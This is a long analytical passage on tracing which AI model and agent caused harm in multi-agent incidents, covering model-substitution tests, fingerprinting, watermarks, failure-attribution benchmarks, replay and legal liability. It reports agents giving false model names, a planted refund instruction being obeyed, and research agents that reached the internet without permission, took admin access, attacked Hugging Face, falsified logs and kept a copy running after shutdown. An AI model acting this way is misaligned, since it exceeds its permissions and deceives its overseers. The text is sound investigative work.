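1. Choose a set of prompts and send each one several times to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model.
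2. Score each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character.
3. Average the scores for pairs within the trusted sample, pairs within the suspect sample, and pairs with one answer from each.
4. Calculate D = average within trusted + average within suspect − 2 × average between the two.
5. Mix the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. Repeat this 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these values are as large as the original D, conclude that the service differs from the trusted copy.

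If two answers agree at 30 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, D is 0. If answers from different samples agree at only 22 positions on average, D is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22) = 16. The random splits show how large D can get by chance.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues had models continue passages from Wikipedia. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model at a median rate of 77.4% across versions. In a comparison of 13 models, it always detected when one model had been replaced with another, except for some swaps between closely related Llama models, which it detected about three quarters of the time.

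In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one company's version of one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. A failed test does not prove that a company swapped the model, since compression or faulty settings can also change the answers.

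For an investigator, the main limitation is that the test measures the service's current behavior. In the invoice case, someone could send vendor C hundreds of requests for Maple, and vendor C would probably pass, because it does serve Maple when Maple's provider is available. The one request that went to Rowan weeks earlier would not affect the new samples.

A dishonest provider could exploit this weakness. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that randomly mix answers from the advertised model and a substitute to hide the swap. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) developed IRIS, a test that can detect such mixtures. It asks a service for random digits or strings, because each model's answers to such requests are biased in their own way. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with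 false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. The 85% covers only pairs of models that a pilot test had shown to be different enough.

Honest providers can also fail these tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature, system prompts and other settings, usually without documenting them, so a comparison with one standard set-up can mistake these choices for a different model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models with each of three system messages and compared them with the same models without a system message. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases. For three of the models, a system message containing a single space was enough to cause this error.

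Wang and colleagues propose testing which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar tools with different names. Their test gave one false alarm in the same 15 cases and told apart all 630 pairs of different models in another experiment. The test takes about 1,000 requests, so it also requires a service that is still running.

### Services that sell access under false names

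A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to a well-known model without disclosing where its answers come from, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three services, and the fingerprints of 11 of the 24 endpoints most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. Guan cites this 46% failure rate in the case for signed outputs.

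On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. This is good evidence that the model was not GPT-5, but weaker evidence that it was GLM-4-9B. Its answers were much further from the stored GLM-4-9B fingerprint than the real GPT-5's answers were from the GPT-5 fingerprint, so the services may have used a model missing from the researchers' library.

The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three services, but it answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited how much the model could reason before answering. An investigator could therefore identify the right model and still blame it for mistakes that a reseller's settings caused.

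### Recognising a model from its answers

The fingerprints in the shadow API audit came from LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. LLMmap sends a service up to eight questions and uses a trained classifier to compare the answers with those of known models. Its developers chose questions that different models answer differently but that each model answers consistently, even when its operator changes its instructions. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. Asking a model for its name was much less reliable. One of Microsoft's Phi-3 models answered that it was GPT-4, and one of Alibaba's Qwen2 models named DeepMind.

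After an incident, investigators often have only text that an agent has already written, so they can't choose the prompts it responded to. Much of the evidence on this harder problem comes from coding agents. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) examined 33,580 proposed code changes from five agents and identified which agent wrote them with an F1 score of 97.2%. The F1 score penalises both missed and false identifications.

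*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied the same number of changes after removing obvious signatures, such as lines beginning "Generated with". The overall F1 score was still 0.96, but one agent had written 65% of the changes. When each agent counted equally, the score was 0.84. Nearly all the useful evidence came from the descriptions and commit messages (short notes on each change), and very little came from the code. Both studies identify products rather than the models behind them.

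*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion. The researchers had agents running on 15 models attack decoy servers, and tried to identify each model from what the servers recorded. The decoys prompted each agent to name its model, and two of them also required short written explanations. Agents often gave the name of a retired model first. On one decoy, agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore ignored retired models and placeholders, and used the first name that remained.

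That name was correct in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Writing style alone identified the model in 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Using the name when there was one, and writing style when there wasn't, raised accuracy to between 90% and 92%.

The researchers then instructed agents running on six of the models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on style fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. A stated name is therefore strong evidence if the attacker is careless, but style is more reliable if the attacker may have planned for an investigation.

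### Marks placed during generation

In a simple watermarking scheme, software selects half of the vocabulary before each new token, using a secret key and the preceding words, and slightly raises the scores of the selected tokens. Anyone with the key can later count the selected tokens in a text. They should make up about 50% of the tokens in text without the watermark.

Suppose 70% of the tokens in marked text are selected tokens, compared with an expected 50% in unmarked text. A 200-token marked answer would then have about 140 selected tokens instead of 100, which would almost never happen by chance. A 20-token marked verdict would have about 14 instead of 10, but about 6% of unmarked texts of that length would also have at least 14.

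In the implicit execution tracing method that came up earlier as a substitute for missing logs, each agent has its own key. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, explain how an auditor uses the keys to divide a joint text among its authors:

1. Score every token against each agent's key.
2. Average the scores over a sliding window of 64 tokens.
3. Look for points where a different agent's key starts to fit best.
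4. Assign each stretch between those points to the agent whose key fits it best.

The method's token accuracy of 82% to 87% comes from conversations among agents that all ran on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two ordinary watermarks adapted for the same task reached 74% to 83%, and language models asked to identify which agent wrote the text reached at most 32%. A method that ignored the marks and compared the text with a typical profile of each agent reached 73% to 77%, so the marks improved accuracy by only about 5 to 12 percentage points in these conversations.

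Light editing did little damage. The researchers gave the method the correct boundaries between agents and measured how much accuracy fell after each change:

| Change to the text | Relative fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cutting it to 75% of its length | 0.6% |
| Translating it into French and back | 2.4% |
| Translating it into Chinese and back | 5.3% |
| Replacing 10% of segments with unmarked text | 5.6% |

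The losses would probably be larger if the method also had to find the boundaries. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases the marks, and did not test edits meant to remove them.

The same method scored much lower, at 21.5% to 24.5%, on a different task. Without agent names, a small model had to use the labels the method recovered to decide which agent had caused a failure. Even with the original names, the small model was right only 33% to 54% of the time.

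The method is a poor fit for the invoice case because Rowan's verdict is much shorter than the 64-token window. Someone running an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out.

### How much one match proves

Suppose investigators recover the text of the verdict and have 20 candidate models, all equally likely to have written it. Their test matches a text to the model that wrote it 95% of the time, and to any given wrong model 5% of the time. If the test matches the verdict to Rowan, the probability that Rowan wrote it is 50%, not 95%.

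To see why, imagine 400 such verdicts, of which Rowan wrote 20. The test correctly matches 19 of those 20 to Rowan. It also wrongly matches 5% of the other 380, which is another 19. Of the 38 verdicts that match Rowan, only half are Rowan's. The general formula is:

odds after the matches = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-match rate)^(number of independent matches)

Here the odds before the test are 1 to 19, and a match multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. One match makes the odds 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent match makes them 19 to 1, or 95%. The result depends heavily on the number of candidates:

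| Equally likely candidates | After one match | After two independent matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 50% | 95% |
| 100 | 16% | 78% |

Shortening the list of candidates can therefore be as useful as running another test. If vendor B's AI bill of materials lists only Maple and Rowan, a single match is enough to reach 95%. This assumes the list is complete. If the gateway had used a third model, both of the test's possible answers would be wrong.

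Zhang and colleagues measured error rates for real tests in a small trial with three honest endpoints and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap missed 5% of the swaps and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. Gao and colleagues' equality test missed 18.67% of the swaps and wrongly flagged honest endpoints 4.67% of the time.

With these rates, an endpoint that has swapped its model is about 17 times as likely to fail the equality test as one that hasn't, but an endpoint that hasn't swapped is only about five times as likely to pass as one that has. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than a failure. Even a failure can leave considerable doubt. If 10% of services swap models, about 66% of those that fail the test will have swapped.

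### Two tests on the same text

The 95% figure after two matches assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that if Rowan did not write the verdict, a false match on the first test does not make a false match on the second more likely. Two tests on the same text rarely meet this condition. Suppose Maple wrote the verdict, but vendor B had told it to answer in one short, formal sentence, which is how Rowan usually writes. Both tests could then wrongly point to Rowan because of that style.

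In Wang and colleagues' experiment with system messages, the equality test and a second text-based test, called RUT, were often wrong together. Each test should have given a false alarm about 5% of the time, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 1 in 400 cases. According to the detailed results, both were wrong in 7 of the 15 cases, because changing the system message affected the text that both tests relied on.

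In the example with 20 candidates, suppose that half of the first test's false matches also match on the second test. After two matches, the probability that Rowan wrote the verdict is then about 66% instead of 95%. If the second test repeats all of the first test's false matches, the probability stays at about 50%.

Two tests can agree about an endpoint for reasons other than which model it runs. In the shadow API audit, LLMmap and the equality test agreed on whether to flag 21 of the 24 endpoints. Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as independent evidence, and the tests did use different questions. But a hidden system prompt could make an endpoint fail both, so the agreement is better evidence that something about the service was unusual than that its model was not the one claimed.

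Splitting a long answer in two and testing each half doesn't solve the problem either, because the same prompt influenced both halves. Zhang and colleagues, who developed IRIS, make the similar point that evidence builds up over independent requests, not within one long response. Investigators who have only one answer should look for a different kind of evidence. A charge for Rowan at the right time on vendor C's bill would add much more than another test of the wording, because the prompt's style could not have affected which model vendor C charged for.

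### What defeats the tests after an incident

An agent that breaks into a server or makes a payment may write very little prose. Linden's payment request consists mainly of an amount and an account number, both copied from the invoice, so almost any model would have written the same thing. A long series of commands is more promising for identifying the model. Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier method that identified the model family from an attacker's typed commands in 98% of sessions. But the test included only seven models, each from a different family, and one attack scenario. The log of more than 17,000 events at Hugging Face might have contained enough commands for such a method, but a single command would not be enough.

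Further training makes it harder to say what counts as a match. Gao and colleagues' test could detect a change more than half the time after a model had trained on 1,000 examples. A customer who used it to compare Cursor's Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 would probably find that they differ, and might wrongly conclude that they are unrelated. Tool choices may be better evidence of which base model a model came from. Wang and colleagues studied three models that had the same extra training but different base models. Each model's tool choices were closer to its own base model's than to those of the other two.

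A developer can also imitate a model's fingerprint by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's tool choices, the small model passed the test on situations it had seen in training but failed on new ones. An auditor can therefore catch an imitator by keeping some questions secret. This doesn't help when the only evidence is text that an agent has already written.

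Delegation also makes these tests harder, because the next agent in the chain may rewrite an answer before anyone saves it. The retailer received vendor B's report that the invoice was verified, not Rowan's original sentence. If a model wrote that report, a fingerprint would at best identify that model, and the retailer might blame it for a mistake it had only passed on. Investigators should therefore test the earliest copy of the text they can find, which here is the one vendor B's harness kept.

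All of these methods except watermarking need examples from the model that wrote the output, and that model may no longer be available. OpenAI shut down the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and outsiders had never had access to it. A fingerprinting tool limited to public models could only have named the wrong model or reported that the model was unknown. Similarly, 4 of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues published their audit.

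Auditors can prepare for models being retired by sending each public model a standard set of questions while it is available and keeping the answers. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, each round of sampling would cost less than a dollar per model. Only the developer can sample an internal model, so it would have to do so before shutting the model down.

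## Finding the agent whose step caused the harm

Even if investigators know which model wrote every message in a delegation chain, they still have to work out which message caused the harm. In the invoice example, the purchasing agent, which runs on Linden, ordered the payment after vendor B told it that the invoice was verified. If vendor B's report had been correct, Linden would probably not have paid, so a checking agent that never used the payment tool may have made the decisive mistake.

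Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives a simple example of why the last step can mislead. A customer-support agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call moved the money, but it only carried out a decision the agent had already made.

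### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the responsible step by reading a transcript. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Software had assembled all but one of these systems automatically, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, using this definition:

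decisive step = the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success

In the invoice case, correcting either Rowan's verdict or Linden's payment request would have stopped the payment. Rowan's verdict came first, so the checking agent would be at fault under the benchmark's rule. The rule works less well if vendor A's harness sent only the first page. The original mistake was then in ordinary software, but the rule requires choosing an agent, so Rowan could be blamed for a reasonable answer.

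The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The models did much worse, scoring at most 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step across three methods: reading the whole transcript at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. On Magentic-One's longer runs, the best step score was under 9%.

### Results from 2026

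Newer models are considerably better at this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Who&When transcripts. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent most often, in 66.7% of the short runs and 82.1% of the long ones. Other models were slightly better at naming the step.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three agent systems. It includes both what each agent received and what it wrote, and investigators can rerun the agents. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to find the decisive step from a language model's internal values as the model processes the transcript. The table lists some of the best step scores from the three studies.

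| Test data | Method | Correct step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | GPT-5.6 Terra reads the transcript | 52.4% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs | Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent runs | ReCast | 35.7% | Jin and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | An agent reads the trace and reruns steps | 33.0% | Chen and colleagues |
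| Who&When Pro | ReCast, trained on other runs from this benchmark | 91.4% | Jin and colleagues |

The first two scores are imprecise because they appear to come from test sets of only about 63 and 28 runs. Random error alone could move the 39.3% by about 18 points either way. On all 182 usable Who&When runs, ReCast scored 45.4% on the short runs and 33.3% on the long ones. Progress on TraceElephant has been slow. *RecordRoute* (November 2026) reports 27.1% for a method trained on part of that benchmark.

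To identify the model, investigators need to know which step caused the harm as well as which agent took it. Vendor B's checking agent might make ten model calls for one invoice, and the gateway could send nine to Maple and one to Rowan. Knowing only that the checking agent was at fault would then leave two possible models.

These methods are more useful for producing a shortlist. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent runs, ReCast's top five choices included the labelled step 78% of the time. Checking five steps against the records would be much faster than checking a whole transcript, but a person would still miss the decisive step in about one case in five.

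### How a program can score well without tracing the cause

ReCast's 91.4% on Who&When Pro is probably a poor guide to real incidents. The benchmark's developers created its failures by inserting an error into each run. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scored each step by its words alone, without comparing it with other steps. In the two agent systems that record reasoning, the classifier found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs. Common words such as "already" and "now" were among its most useful clues. Xu and Gao did not test ReCast, but its score may partly reflect similar clues.

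Natural mistakes do not leave the same traces as inserted ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current step's words each scored 50.3% overall. The classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. Their tie therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of the two kinds.

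The definition of the decisive step can also make a trivial method look accurate. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines failures in which agents often left something undone. A method that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because the labels mark the step where the agent gave up as the mistake.

The benchmarks' definitions can assign responsibility for the same run to different agents. Under TraceElephant's rule, a later agent is responsible if it has the job of catching an error and misses it. Suppose the retailer had told its purchasing agent to compare every account number with the supplier's file. The checking agent would still be responsible for the payment under Who&When's definition, but the purchasing agent would be responsible under TraceElephant's. Investigators therefore have to choose a rule before they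 can count an answer as correct.

### Missing logs, false logs and several vendors

TraceElephant provides good evidence that missing records make it harder to find the responsible agent and step. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving only what each agent wrote, accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the agent fell from 66% to 54%. An investigator who has vendor B's report but not its prompt is in a similar position and could not tell whether Rowan had overlooked the second page or never received it.

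Missing reasoning can lower accuracy even more. In one of the systems that Xu and Gao studied, removing the agent's reasoning text lowered three models' step accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points, from a little under 60%. Customers of commercial models often can't read this text.

None of these benchmarks appears to contain logs that an agent falsified, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In the closest test, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. In the original runs, the reasoning had stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on such runs had learned to rely on that stopping point, and their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. The added text was not meant to deceive, so a deliberate forgery might do more harm.

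The benchmarks also don't appear to include chains that mix vendors' models. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), all 184 Who&When failures came from agents running on GPT-4o. So there is little evidence on how well these methods would work on the invoice case, where several companies would each supply part of the transcript.

### Counterfactual replay

A more direct way to test whether a step mattered is to change it and run the rest again. For the invoice, investigators would:

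1. Restore the agents, files and messages to their state just before Rowan's answer.
2. Replace the false verdict with a correct one and let the agents continue.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the retailer pays.
4. Do the same with the original verdict, as a control.
5. Subtract the first payment rate from the second.

The difference estimates the causal contribution that Hu and colleagues define. The control is necessary because agents behave differently from run to run, so a rerun might avoid the payment even if nobody changed anything.

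*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to score 13 models on 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office. Each model read a failed run, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, which served as the control. Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, but the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when its original action was replayed at a random step, so without a control, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

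A repair can succeed at a step other than the one where the trouble began. In one run, an agent failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Seven models proposed a better email at step 43, and all five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five controls. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none of the controls. Both changes helped, so replay alone could not identify a single cause.

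Shah proposes a different test that does not require a correct answer. At each step, the software has the same model redo its decision, reruns everything that follows, and checks whether the outcome changes. An early, irrelevant step can appear important because rerunning it also gives every later decision another chance to turn out differently. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero.

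Shah's rule can reverse the answer from Who&When, which picks the earliest decisive step. If Linden declines to pay in 10% of reruns after reading the false report, its decision has a small effect, and Shah's rule would select it given enough reruns to measure that effect. With 20 reruns, the effect might be indistinguishable from zero. Shah's test could also miss Rowan's mistake, because asking Rowan again would change nothing if it gave the same false verdict every time.

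Some methods estimate what a rerun would do without performing one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge whether repairing a step would have prevented the failure. It reports step accuracy on Who&When 3.45 points above the previous best on the long runs and 4.40 points above it on the short ones. But Who&When's labels are also expert judgements about imagined corrections, so matching them is weaker evidence than an actual rerun.

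### When replay stops working

Investigators can manage randomness with enough reruns. Five are too few for a close question, since in about 6% of such tests an event with a 50% chance will happen every time or not at all. Rare mistakes are harder to investigate, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that usually happened again when they restarted the agent. If Rowan makes a particular mistake once in 1,000 attempts, hundreds of reruns may all produce a correct verdict. Investigators could then conclude that the mistake is rare, but not that Rowan didn't make it in the original run.

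Updates are a more serious problem, because the provider may have changed Rowan since the payment, and a rerun would then test the new version. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to preserve old versions. If the provider has withdrawn the original, as OpenAI did with its internal model in the July case, investigators can only substitute another model. Testing the substitute can show whether it would have made the same mistake, but not how often the original would have.

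Investigators also have to restore the tools and data the agents were working with. Canale and Soulis used a simulation that let them reproduce every earlier tool result exactly. In the invoice case, vendor B's supplier records may have changed, and vendor D can't send another $48,000 for each test. Investigators would need a mock payment tool and old copies of several companies' records.

Even when everything is available, replay may not add much to a good reading of the trace. On TraceElephant, replay raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

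### Dividing responsibility among several causes

The simplest theory of causation is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test gives a strange result when either of two acts would have been enough. Suppose two agents check the invoice, both wrongly approve it, and the retailer needs only one approval. If either agent had rejected the invoice, the other's approval would still have led to the payment, so neither approval counts as a cause under the test.

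Theories of actual causation address this by letting some other facts vary. In an early version by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the first approval counts as a cause because the payment would have depended on it if the second checker had refused. By the same test, both approvals are causes, but the theory does not by itself divide responsibility between them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, do provide shares. Suppose vendor B's false report combines with a second mistake, the purchasing agent's failure to compare the account number with the supplier's file. Investigators estimate the chance of payment in all four cases:

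| False report? | Comparison skipped? | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 90% |

Removing only the false report lowers the chance of payment by 80 points, and removing only the skipped comparison lowers it by 70. These effects add up to 150 points, although the two mistakes together raised the chance by only 90. To get the Shapley values, investigators add the mistakes in each possible order and average the increases:

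- False report: (20 + 80) ÷ 2 = 50 points
- Skipped comparison: (10 + 70) ÷ 2 = 40 points

The shares now add up to 90. Shah tested this approach on an artificial case in which two steps together caused the failure and a third was irrelevant. The method gave the first two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about zero. Shah has not validated it on real incidents. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of steps. Twenty steps have more than a million possible combinations, so software has to estimate the values from a sample.

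The division of blame also depends on what investigators count as a separate contributor. If a harmful payment requires one mistake by the purchasing agent and one by vendor B, each gets half the blame. But if vendor B splits its check between two agents and both must fail for the payment to go through, each of the three agents gets a third, so vendor B's share rises to two thirds even though it added a safeguard.

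### Accountability weights

Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes dividing responsibility by the authority each agent received. A delegation degree of 0 means that a sub-agent can only recommend an action, and 1 means that it can act without review. If the degrees along a chain are α1, α2 and so on, the weight of agent *j* is:

weight(*j*) = α1 × α2 × … × α*j* × (1 − α*j*+1)

The last agent has nobody to delegate to, so its weight is the product of all the degrees. Suppose the purchasing agent gives the supplier check to a first agent with degree 0.9. That agent passes work to a second with degree 0.5, which passes work to a third with degree 0.8. The weights are:

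- First agent: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45
- Second agent: 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.09
- Third agent: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

They add up to 0.90, although Sun states that the weights always sum to 1. When the formula is written out, every term cancels except the first degree:

(α1 − α1α2) + (α1α2 − α1α2α3) + α1α2α3 = α1

The claim therefore holds only if the first degree is 1. In the appendix, Sun notices the problem for a chain with one sub-agent and sets that agent's weight to 1 by definition, but repeats the incorrect sum for longer chains. A more natural fix is to give the missing 0.10 to the purchasing agent at the root, which kept that authority.

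Sun also derives a ceiling on any one agent's weight. For this chain it is 1 − (1 − 0.9)³ = 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. The ceiling is correct, but one step of its proof is wrong, because it would limit the first agent's weight to 0.09 when the actual weight is 0.45. The corrected sum gives a tighter ceiling on any sub-agent's weight, equal to the first degree, which is 0.9 here.

More seriously, the weights ignore what the agents did. If the second agent invented a match with a real supplier and the other two worked perfectly, the second agent would still get a weight of only 0.09. Sun suggests using the weights after an incident to find the agent with the most responsibility, but here the first agent would have the highest weight. The weights are better evidence of who had authority to decide, and only if the companies recorded the degrees before the incident. Otherwise, each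 company could argue afterwards for the degrees that favoured it. The first version of Sun's paper contains no experiments.

### Using these results in an inquiry

A model can explain a failure persuasively and still be wrong about its causes. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tested models on failures by agents that work with images as well as text. With the best set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, the explanations of how errors spread scored 84.9 out of 100 for agreement in meaning, but the links the model drew from one event to the next scored only 2.9. Investigators should therefore check each link against the records.

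Relying on agreement between several models is not much safer. In 87% of cases in Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose. This was the highest rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked only eighth at repairing the failures. The models may all misidentify mistakes in the same way.

Replay can support a stronger but narrower claim, such as "with a correct report, this purchasing agent would have paid in about 10% of cases instead of 90%." That helps a retailer decide what to fix. It does not establish that vendor B was careless or broke a promise, and a court may apply a different test of causation.

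Failure attribution can lead investigators to the call that produced the false report, but they still need a record of which model served that call to connect it to Rowan. If attribution completeness, the share of actions whose full chain the records preserve, is low, the decisive call may be missing from the records.

A single number for vendor B's share of the blame would hide most of these choices. An inquiry that publishes one should also state which mistakes it counted, what it replaced them with, which model versions it ran and how many times it ran them. Vendor B could then repeat the calculation with different assumptions and see whether its share changed.

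## Whether legal responsibility depends on identifying the model

In the invoice example, the retailer might recover its $48,000 from vendor B, which reported that the invoice was verified, without learning that Rowan had checked it. Whether it can depends on the kind of claim and where the retailer brings it.

### Tracing agents or judging companies

Srinivasan, in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the law should require companies to log every handoff and tie every agent to its developer. A plaintiff normally has to prove who caused the harm. If the retailer sued vendor B, vendor B could blame vendor C for switching models, vendor C could blame Rowan's developer, and Rowan's developer could blame vendor A for sending only one page. Without a record of what passed at each handoff, the retailer could not disprove any of these explanations, and the court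 could not divide the fault.

According to Srinivasan, existing US doctrines don't solve this problem. The rules on defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the components in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose a sub-agent while running. An employer answers for its staff because it authorised their work, but no person may have authorised a particular combination of agents. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable together, but they need evidence of what each contributed. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the company can still argue that another company's AI was at fault.

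In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) would instead start from the company's decisions. They argue that an inquiry into why a model misbehaved helps the company's defence, because it makes ordinary management failures look like a new and mysterious problem. Their main example is a 64-day timeline of the July intrusion, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but shut nothing down. On 5 July, an alert showed that agents had gained administrator access to the package server. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. It shut down the research models on 23 July, three days after confirming their involvement, and found a last copy still running on 29 July.

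Whether it was careless or reasonable to resume the tests on 7 July doesn't depend on whether the internal model later accounted for 95% of the attacking agents or 50%. This is a strong reason to examine the company's decisions first when everyone knows which company that is. But the retailer has never heard of vendor C, so it couldn't start with its decisions. A company's decisions are also hard to judge without evidence about its models, because whether it should have foreseen an attack depends partly on what its models had done before.

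Both sides reject the excuse that "the AI did it", but they differ over what investigators need before they can hold a company responsible. Srinivasan thinks a missing handoff record can defeat the claim. Under Nguyen and colleagues' approach, a court could judge vendor B's decision to discard the served model's name in its own right.

For a chain with several vendors, Srinivasan has the better argument, but the proposed logs would not necessarily identify the model. They would record the acting agent, its instructions, its outputs and its developer. Vendor B could comply with an entry that read "checking agent, built by vendor B" and did not name Rowan. The entry would still show that vendor B had received only one page, and that would help the retailer decide whether to sue vendor A more than Rowan's name would.

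Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. The retailer could then sue vendor A without tracing the rest of the chain, and vendor A would have to find the records.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for "high-risk" systems. These logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The article lists specific contents only for some biometric systems, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It does not mention which model was served, so a company could probably comply without recording it.

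Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. SpringLex reproduces the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. If these rules covered the invoice agents, vendors A and B and the retailer would have to keep their own logs. Vendor C only forwards requests and is probably neither a provider nor a deployer of either agent, so the next day it could delete the only record of the switch to Rowan.

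Contracts could close this gap. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Vendor A could use such an agreement to obtain the served model's name with every verdict, although the article does not specifically require this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of the duty to agree in writing punishable by fines and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems.

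| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logs, retention and supplier agreements for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents by providers of high-risk systems | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or the dates above |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Not postponed, according to National Law Review |

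Sources disagree about when Article 73 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, as does Digital Policy Alert for AI in certain regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The regulation's wording supports the earlier date, because it postpones only three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in another chapter. But one of the postponed sections defines which systems are high-risk, and until it applies it is hard to tell which providers have to report. A provider that waits therefore takes a legal risk, though perhaps a small one.

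The high-risk rules probably would not apply to the invoice agents, because paying a shop's suppliers does not clearly fit any of the listed uses, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. If the retailer used the same agents to screen job applicants, the rules would apply from December 2027, but an agent already on the market by then would usually be exempt until its design changed significantly. Companies might disagree about whether replacing Maple with Rowan counts as such a change.

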